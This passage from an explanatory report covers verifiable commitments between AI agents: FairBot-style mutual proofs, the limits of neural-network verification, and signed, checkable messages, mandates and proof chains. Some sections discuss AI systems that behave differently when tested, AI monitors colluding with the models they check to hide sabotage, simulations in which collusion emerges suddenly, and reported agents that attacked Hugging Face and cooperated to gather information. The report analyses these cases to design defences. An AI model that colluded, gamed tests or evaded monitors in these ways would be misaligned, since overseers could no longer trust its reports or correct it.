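The two sides also need compatible logics. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough for both sets of axioms to include a common core in which the argument works, and they may contradict each other elsewhere. For example, two FairBots would still cooperate if one assumed that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other assumed that it is inconsistent.

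An opponent can exploit a FairBot that has false axioms, though. For example, a program that cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1 will always defect, but a FairBot that assumes Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent would "prove" that the program cooperates.

Finally, an agent must be able to reason about the other agent's code. FairBot defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove, even if that program would in fact cooperate. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards people for writing code that others can verify.

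Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that shows why test results are not enough when an agency doesn't want to reveal its code. If each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so here both sides defect. If the family sees only how the agency's program behaved on a fixed set of test cases, the agency can substitute a program that passes all of them and pads the price in the actual deal. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them.

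### What can be proved about neural networks

FairBot is a few lines of code, whereas a large language model is made up of hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove what such a model will do. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still listed the gap between their toy programs and language models as a problem for future work.

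Most proofs about neural networks are robustness bounds, which state that the network's answer stays the same, or its output stays within certain limits, if the input changes only slightly. Suppose a tiny network scores payments for fraud with the formula

score = max(0, 2x − y) − max(0, x − 1)

and the agent blocks any payment with a score above 1. Let *x* lie between 1 and 1.2, and *y* between 0.5 and 0.6. The first part is then between 1.4 and 1.9, and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the score is between 1.2 and 1.9. This proves that the agent blocks every payment in that range.

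For these inputs the formula simplifies to x − y + 1, so its true limits are 1.4 and 1.7. The first calculation gave wider limits because it let *x* take different values in the two parts. In a network with many layers, such errors accumulate until the limits are too wide to be useful.

Each "max" either passes its value on or gives zero, so solvers get exact answers by splitting the problem into cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used this approach to verify properties of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 "max" units, which gives up to 2^300 cases, but the solver can rule out most of them without examining each one.

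In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues extended a later solver so that it also produces proofs. The proofs use a list of multipliers for inequalities, much like the certificate that showed the flight and hotel were over budget.

The annual competition for these solvers has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters since 2022. Llama 4 Maverick has almost 3,000 times as many. In the classifier's easiest problems, only one pixel of the image can change. A robustness bound also covers only inputs close to a known one, while a negotiation can produce inputs unlike any that have been tested.

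Another approach is to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues did this for 151 very small networks, built like language models and trained to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. A computer can try all of these, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

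Gross and colleagues therefore used interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its answers. If one part of the network finds the largest number and another copies it to the output, a proof can deal with each part separately and cover many lists at once. They tried 102 ways of constructing these proofs. Better explanations of the network gave stronger guarantees, but shorter proofs tended to guarantee less accuracy. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to assume these all add up in the worst possible way, which will probably be a much bigger problem in larger networks.

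### Why "will not deceive" is not yet a specification

Even with a method that worked for large models, the two sides would have to decide what to prove. Deception usually means trying to make someone believe something you don't believe yourself. A specification that rules out deception would therefore have to define what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve in terms of its weights and internal values, and neither has an accepted definition. FIPA's designers had the same problem with sincerity, but the program is now far harder to analyse.

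Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. The two sides could agree that the model must never assert anything the probe marks as false. But a proof of this would establish only that the probe doesn't mark the model's assertions as false. The model could still deceive people where the probe is wrong, or mislead them with true statements.

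Proofs of average accuracy don't solve the problem either. An agency's agent that is proven to give false answers to at most 1% of questions could still lie about the booking that would make it the most money.

### A small program that makes the promise

One way around these difficulties is to let a small program make the commitment and use the neural network only as an adviser. For example, the agency could send this program:

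```
advice = network(conversation)
if checker accepts a proof that the family will book at 900 or less:
    quote = min(advice, 900)
else:
    quote = advice
```

The agency promises that if the checker accepts the proof, the quote will be at most 900 euros. The proof treats the advice as an arbitrary number *a*, and min(*a*, 900) is never more than 900, so nobody has to analyse the network.

The family can send a similar program, which books if it has a proof that the quote will be at most 900 euros. The two programs are then in the same position as two FairBots. Let A be "the agency quotes at most 900" and B be "the family books". Their rules give □B → A and □A → B, and by Löb's theorem both happen if the proofs fit within the programs' limits. The agents' networks can still write the messages that suggest hotels and request a lower price.

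As with the Airlock, this works only if all the network's actions go through the small program. The promise also covers only what the program can express. The network could recommend a noisy room at 900 euros, or describe the hotel misleadingly, without breaking the promise.

For an exchange of this kind, an escrow service that releases the booking and the payment together would be simpler, if both sides accept one. Mutual proofs make more sense when no third party can hold what they are exchanging, such as a promise to keep information secret. But the small program must then control all access to the information, which is difficult if the network has already read it.

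### Could AI systems use this against people?

The same tools could help AI systems collude against the people they work for. The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and ARIA have both raised this worry. Many safety measures use one AI system to check another, for example by having a second model look for sabotage in the first one's work. If the two could make binding promises to each other, the second might agree to overlook the sabotage in return for a favour, and distrust between AI systems would no longer protect people.

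Duclaux and colleagues model this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent and defecting means reporting the other system. They let populations of eight simple programs, including FairBot, evolve so that the more successful programs became more common. When the programs could read all of each other's code, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative, which here means full collusion.

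They then gave the programs only partial information about each other, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it was facing a suitable partner. When the required confidence was 80%, every population defected at an information level of 0.47 and cooperated fully at 0.48. When it was 50%, a level of 0.14 was enough, or only 0.07 if the information was about the program's text instead of its behaviour.

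These figures are weak evidence about real systems, because they depend on which eight programs took part and on assumptions about the lengths of certain proofs. But they suggest that collusion can appear suddenly as AI systems learn more about each other.

Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how much AI systems can find out about each other. Their theorem about hidden changes supports this, since systems that can't detect a broken promise can't make their own conduct depend on whether the promise is kept. But those limits may be hard to impose on copies of the same model, which start with much in common, and they would also prevent useful cooperation between the family's agent and the agency's.

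Another reply is that AI systems may not need formal proofs to collude. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some of which ended their own runs to get information for others. They did this without proving anything about each other's code. Withholding proof tools would not prevent all collusion, but the tools could still make collusion more reliable, especially between systems from different companies.

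It also helps that people can read any code simple enough for proofs of this kind. An inspector could easily recognise a small program that commits an agent to "I won't report you if you don't report me". This protects people only if they examine every program that agents can use to make commitments, and AI systems can't secretly set up others.

The table of programs suggests a more direct defence. FairBot and PrudentBot never cooperate with DefectBot, because it always defects. The designers of a monitoring system could use a small program that sends every report to a person, whatever the network advises, and prove that it always does so. No other system could then obtain a binding promise that the monitor will withhold a report. The network could still write a misleading report, so people would have to check a sample of the monitored work themselves.

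## What a claim must carry so that others can check it later

People who check an agent's work later weren't part of the exchange, so they depend on what its messages preserve. Suppose that in March the agency's agent offers the family three nights for at most 2,000 euros and sends a proof. Hotel Aurora costs 900 euros, a second hotel costs 540, and a third, in Zurich, costs 500 Swiss francs, for which the agency allows 550 euros. The total is 1,990 euros. The family's agent checks the proof, then books the hotels.

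By August the family has paid 2,015 euros. Its travel insurance pays compensation if an agency breaks a price guarantee. The insurer's agent has never dealt with the agency and has to work out what the agency promised, whether the proof supported it, and why the total was higher.

### The fields of a checkable message

This message would give the insurer's agent what it needs. All the details are fictional except ML-DSA, a real signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

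```
claim:          total(offer) <= 2000 EUR, including all fees
specification:  sha256:4b1e...
subject:        sha256:a07c...  (offer 7314)
certificate:    offer7314.proof, sha256:e93d...
checker:        smallcheck 2.3, sha256:51d8...
assumptions:    bill(Zurich hotel) <= 550 EUR; no extra axioms
challenge:      8c41f07b...
time:           2026-03-02 10:15 UTC
signer:         key 6d2a...  (the agency's agent)
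authority:      "key 6d2a... may offer trips up to 5000 EUR",
                signed by the agency
expires:        2026-03-04 10:15 UTC
revocation:     address of the agency's list of withdrawn keys
signature:      ML-DSA, over everything above
```

Without the specification's hash, the insurer would have only the words "including all fees". If the agency has since removed tourist tax from its definition of the total, the insurer's agent might check the proof against the new definition. The hash identifies the original text, though somebody still has to keep a copy.

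Without the offer's hash, the agency could produce a different offer and say the proof was about that one. The packet filters didn't need a hash because the kernel already had the code, but the insurer's agent has to know which file to start from.

If the message left out the certificate, the insurer would have to take the family's word that the check succeeded. If it left out the checker's version, the insurer couldn't tell whether the check was careless or the checker had a bug that nobody knew about in March. Old and new versions of the same checker can disagree, as Lean's do over the Collatz "disproof".

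The list of assumptions explains the August bill. The franc had risen, so the hotel in Zurich cost 575 euros instead of 550. Without the list, the insurer would see a valid proof of a claim that turned out false, and might blame the checker. The list also includes any axioms beyond those both sides had agreed on.

The challenge is a random number that the family's agent sends with its request and that the agency must include in its signed reply. It shows that the agency signed the reply after the family's agent chose the number. This prevents replay, which means resending an old message as if it were new. Without the challenge, the agency could resend an offer from January, with a valid proof about prices that no longer apply.

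It shows the insurer much less, because the family and a cooperative agency could have made up the whole exchange in August. The time in the message doesn't help, since the agency wrote it. The insurer needs an outside record, such as an append-only ledger, a list that people can add to but can't alter. If the message's hash has been on the ledger since 2 March, the message existed by then.

A signature ties the message to a key, but the agency could say that the key belonged to a test program with no right to sell. The authority field therefore contains the agency's signed permission. The field could also point to a fuller description of the agent, such as VET's Agent Identity Document.

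Without an expiry date, the family could accept the March offer in July and demand March prices. Revocation covers what nobody can plan for, such as a stolen key. But the agency could abuse revocation by claiming in August that its key was stolen in February. The list of withdrawn keys therefore needs outside timestamps too.

Finally, the signature has to cover every field, or somebody could change the expiry date without invalidating the signature. Both sides also have to write the message in exactly the same way before hashing it, because two programs may list the same fields in a different order and get different hashes. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, solves this with a standard layout for JSON data. Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0* uses that layout so that software in different programming languages computes identical bytes.

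### Proving a property or keeping a record

A hash on a ledger shows that a message existed, but the message may be false. Several 2026 designs offer "proof" of what an agent did, but they differ in how much they prove beyond the existence of a record.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, Proof-Carrying Output, that combines a proof with a record. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a program can always decide. For signed inputs *x*, an output *y* complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns its output with a formal proof of compliance, and anyone who wants to rely on the output has independent validators check the proof.

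Before acting, that person or agent commits the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time to an append-only ledger. The proof stays hidden until an audit. Committing first prevents anyone from acting and then searching for a rule or proof to justify the action. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. They exclude free-form text and don't try to establish that the inputs are authentic or that the rule is correct. For the family's trip, the framework could prove that 900 + 540 + 550 is at most 2,000, but not that the hotel in Zurich will charge 550.

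Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, is more concerned with who the agent is and what it can do. Zhou sets three requirements, lists 12 attacks, and counts how many would get through if one requirement were missing:

| Missing requirement | Attacks left open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's certificate covers its model and all its tools | 6 | A coding agent adds a web browser and keeps its old certificate |
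| Others can verify that the agent ran the declared model | 3 | Somebody replaces the model with an altered version |
| Interactions leave records that reveal tampering | 4 | Somebody edits the log after an incident |

The counts add up to 13 because one attack, shifting the blame to another agent, takes two requirements to stop. The counts are weak evidence that the requirements are sufficient, since Zhou chose both the requirements and the attacks.

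Zhou's certificate contains a hash of the agent's list of tools, and the agent loses access as soon as its tools no longer match the hash. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without affecting the certificate. Checking a certificate takes about 0.1 milliseconds, or about 14 milliseconds if the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to hide some of its tools from competitors.

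Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, concentrate on the record. A contract states whom the agent acts for, what it may do and for how long. A planner proposes each action, a gateway allows or refuses it, and an effector carries it out. The effector is the only component with the passwords needed to change anything, and it has to wait until a recorder has signed an entry. Afterwards, a validator checks that

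- the contract was in force and nobody had revoked it;
- the gateway had allowed every recorded effect;
- no effect followed from a refused request;
- the entries form an unbroken chain of hashes with valid signatures;
- the software versions and inputs match the entries, so that somebody can rerun the session.

If everything passes, the gateway signs a certificate. In a prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to each session, and a log of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes, not counting the saved inputs.

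This "runtime proof of execution" establishes that a log complies with a contract, but whether the log matches what happened depends on the set-up. If somebody leaks the payment password, a booking can go through without a log entry, and the log will still pass. Rhodes and Kang's theorem limits the chance of a false certificate to the sum of the chances that the cryptography is broken, the log is incomplete, an input is undeclared and the clock is wrong. They also note that if a contract authorises harmful actions, those actions can receive valid certificates.

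Other proposals come from drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit drafts, which expire after six months and count only as work in progress.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a log in which each row includes a hash of the previous row, so removing or reordering rows breaks the chain. But the hash covers only the row's number, session, action type, tool, cost, time and previous hash, not the tool's inputs or outputs. Anyone who handles the file could change "book Hotel Aurora" to "book Hotel Belvedere" at the same cost, and the log would still pass the check with its original signature. Rhodes and Kang's entries include hashes of the inputs and effects, so a check would detect the same change.

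Stone's format also includes a checking program in the file. The receiver shouldn't rely on it, because a dishonest sender could supply one that always reports success. Stone acknowledges that an agent could record actions it never took and still produce a valid log.

Three more drafts deal mainly with identity and permission:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, wants agents to sign every operation with a fresh number and the time. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, signatures or replay protection.
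- The IETF's *AAE* (2026) defines a signed permission with three compulsory parts: what the agent may do, under which constraints, and for how long.
- The IETF's *AAP* (2026) adds short-lived permissions that one agent can pass to another, and a time limit within which a revocation has to reach everyone.

Sharif also separates signed assertions, which are only as reliable as the signer, from evidence that anyone can verify, such as a signed hash of a request and its response. The signed hash is evidence of which bytes the signer had, but it doesn't show that the response is true, since a false response can be hashed too.

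### What agent cards and payment mandates carry today

A2A is already in use. Agents find each other through its agent cards, each a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where it accepts messages. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations with a card in August, but only ten had one that a program following the standard could read.

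Signing a card and checking the signature are both optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that a signature's header can give the algorithm, the key's name and a web address for fetching the key. A forger could give their own address, so a client that trusts whatever key it finds there isn't protected against forgery. Ghumare also points out that even with the right key, the signature shows only that the card is intact, and the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation.

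A card describes skills in ordinary language, with tags and examples. A signed card that promises "hotels within your budget" therefore contains no provable specification and no certificate. But A2A messages can carry structured data, so two agents that agreed on the format could exchange messages like the sample above.

Payment mandates come closer to carrying what a later check needs. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a merchant signs the checkout, which states the purchase and its price. If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, containing constraints, the agent's public key and preferably a short expiry time. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate that identifies one particular checkout by its hash. The merchant checks the signatures, recomputes the hash and tests the checkout against each constraint. Signed receipts complete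 the record in case of a dispute.

AP2's mandates include the subject, the signer, the authority, the expiry date and the format version. They don't include a formal proof, but a spending limit doesn't need one. AP2 also lets people define new kinds of constraint, each with its own checking procedure, which could in principle be a proof checker.

Protection against reuse is less complete. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, which might break this rule. To detect reuse, a payment company would have to keep its own record of used mandates. Challenges help only if they are included in the message. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, the documentation of a product that checks mandates, lists the challenge check as skipped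 if the message has none. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover one agent passing its mandate to another.

The table separates what each design proves from what it only records:

| Design | Proves | Only records |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Output | The output follows a published rule, given the inputs | Which inputs somebody supplied, and when |
| Tool certificates | The agent's listed tools match the approved list | Messages between agents |
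| Runtime proof of execution | Every logged effect had permission | What the agent did, if the log is complete |
| AIVS log | Nothing about the actions | The order, tools and costs that the agent reported |
| AAE and AAP | Somebody gave the agent permission | – |
| A2A signed card | The card hasn't changed since signing | The agent's description of itself |
| AP2 mandates | The purchase meets the user's constraints | What the buyer and merchant agreed to |

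### Chains of assumptions and guarantees

The agency's proof assumed that the bill in Zurich would be at most 550 euros. Other agents can prove such an assumption, so that the family doesn't have to take it on trust. Suppose the hotel's agent and the agent of a currency service each added a proof:

| Agent | Assumes | Proves |
|---|---|---|
| Currency service | – | On the day of booking, a franc costs at most 1.10 euros |
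| Hotel | On the day of payment, a franc costs at most 1.10 euros | The bill is at most 550 euros |
| Agency | The bill is at most 550 euros | The total is at most 2,000 euros |

All three proofs are valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The franc cost 1.08 euros when the family booked in March and 1.15 when it paid in August. The currency service's guarantee was about the March rate, but the hotel's assumption was about the August rate. The bill came to 500 × 1.15 = 575 euros and the total to 2,015. No agent made a false claim, so the insurer can't blame the agency for breaking a guarantee.

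The family's agent could have found the gap in March by comparing hashes. The hotel's guarantee and the agency's assumption have the same hash, but the currency service's guarantee and the hotel's assumption don't. A guarantee stronger than the assumption would also suffice. If the currency service had promised at most 1.08 euros on the day of payment, the hotel's assumption would follow, but someone would have to supply a proof, because the hashes would show only that the two statements differ.

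The subjects have to match as well, or the hotel might have proved its claim about a different booking. The dates also have to match. If the currency service's promise expires after two days, so does the whole chain.

Chains can also be circular. The hotel might prove "if the agency pays, we hold the room", and the agency "if the hotel holds the room, we pay". Both statements are true if neither side does anything. Two FairBots avoid this problem through Löb's theorem, but ordinary assumptions and guarantees need a starting point that doesn't depend on the rest.

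Zhou proves a related result about which model produced an output. If one agent in the middle of a chain can't show that it ran its declared model, nobody can trace the later outputs back to a legitimate source, even if every later agent is verifiable. Zhou therefore suggests that agents in the middle use models whose answers are easy to reproduce. In tests of nine models, the average similarity between repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 means identical text. Comparing text this way is cruder than DiFR's method, because one different word early on can change everything after it.

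The result concerns where an output came from. If an unverifiable agent suggests an itinerary, another agent can still use prices signed by the hotels to prove that the itinerary is within budget.

### Many certificates in one

The insurer's agent had to collect and check three certificates. A trip with dozens of subcontractors could involve hundreds. A recursive proof can replace them all with a single proof that somebody has correctly checked the others. This works because checking a proof is itself a computation, which a zkVM can prove like any other.

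Chiesa and Tromer, in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, developed the idea for parties that don't trust each other but want some property to hold at every step of their joint work. Suppose three agents book one hotel each from the family's budget. Each agent receives the total so far with a proof, and produces a new proof of this statement:

I have checked a valid proof that the total was *t*, I have added a payment *p* ≥ 0, and *t* + *p* is at most 2,000.

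The total goes from 0 to 900, then to 1,440 and 1,990. The first agent starts from zero, so it needs no earlier proof. The family's agent checks only the third proof, which covers the first two. With a succinct proof system, checking takes about as long for three payments as for three thousand, and the individual payments can stay secret. An agency can also combine unrelated certificates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 certificates.

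The program that checks the earlier proofs determines what the combined proof means. In the Zurich example, it should also compare each assumption with the guarantee meant to support it. The agents then couldn't have produced a combined proof until somebody fixed the mismatch. If the program skipped the comparison, anyone who received only the combined proof couldn't see the mismatch.

A valid chain also doesn't rule out a second valid chain that branches from the same total. After the first booking, the agency could pass the total of 900 euros to two agents, each of which spends another 1,000. Both chains end at 1,900 euros with a valid proof, but the family owes 2,900. To prevent this, the agents need a ledger that accepts only one successor to each total, or a single program, such as the Airlock, that keeps the total for all of them.

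### When checkers and cryptography age

Rechecking a formal proof with a corrected checker shows whether the proof was valid. To decide whether the family's agent was careless, the insurer's agent also has to know whether the checker version used in March was current then. Rhodes and Kang make a similar distinction for permissions. If a principal revokes a contract on day five, an action taken on day three remains valid, but others can check a separate status to see whether they should still act on its certificate.

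Time affects signatures differently. If somebody learns to forge the agency's signature in 2030, they can write an offer, date it March 2026 and sign it. The agency could also claim that its genuine offers are forgeries. The IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft, acknowledges this problem for stolen keys. Once somebody steals a key, every receipt signed with it is in doubt, and the format gives no way to tell old receipts from new forgeries. The draft suggests using an append-only log or outside witnesses.

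People who need to keep a record for years can also renew it. Before the old signature scheme fails, they sign the whole message, including its old signature, with a newer scheme and put the new hash on a ledger. The ledger relies on cryptography too, so its operator has to renew it before that cryptography fails.

Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to renew. If the proof system fails, a forged proof looks like a genuine one, and the verifier has no evidence to recheck. Only a prover who has kept the secret data can produce a new proof. A combined proof carries a greater risk because it may be all that remains of hundreds of certificates, so it makes sense to keep the originals.

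These precautions became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

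In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, urged a move to the new post-quantum standards. The statement names no algorithm and gives no methods, so agents can't tell from it whether the signatures on their existing records are affected, but they can still start the move. The examples in A2A's and AP2's documentation use elliptic-curve signatures, which are vulnerable to quantum computers in any case.

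New schemes can fail too. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although no production system was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency wants operators of sensitive systems to build in the ability to swap algorithms.

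Each message between agents should therefore name its algorithms, as the sample does for its hashes and signature. The verifier should accept only algorithms on its own list, because a forger would otherwise name the weakest one. For records that have to last, the signer can add two signatures based on different mathematics and the verifier can require both, so a forger would have to break both schemes.
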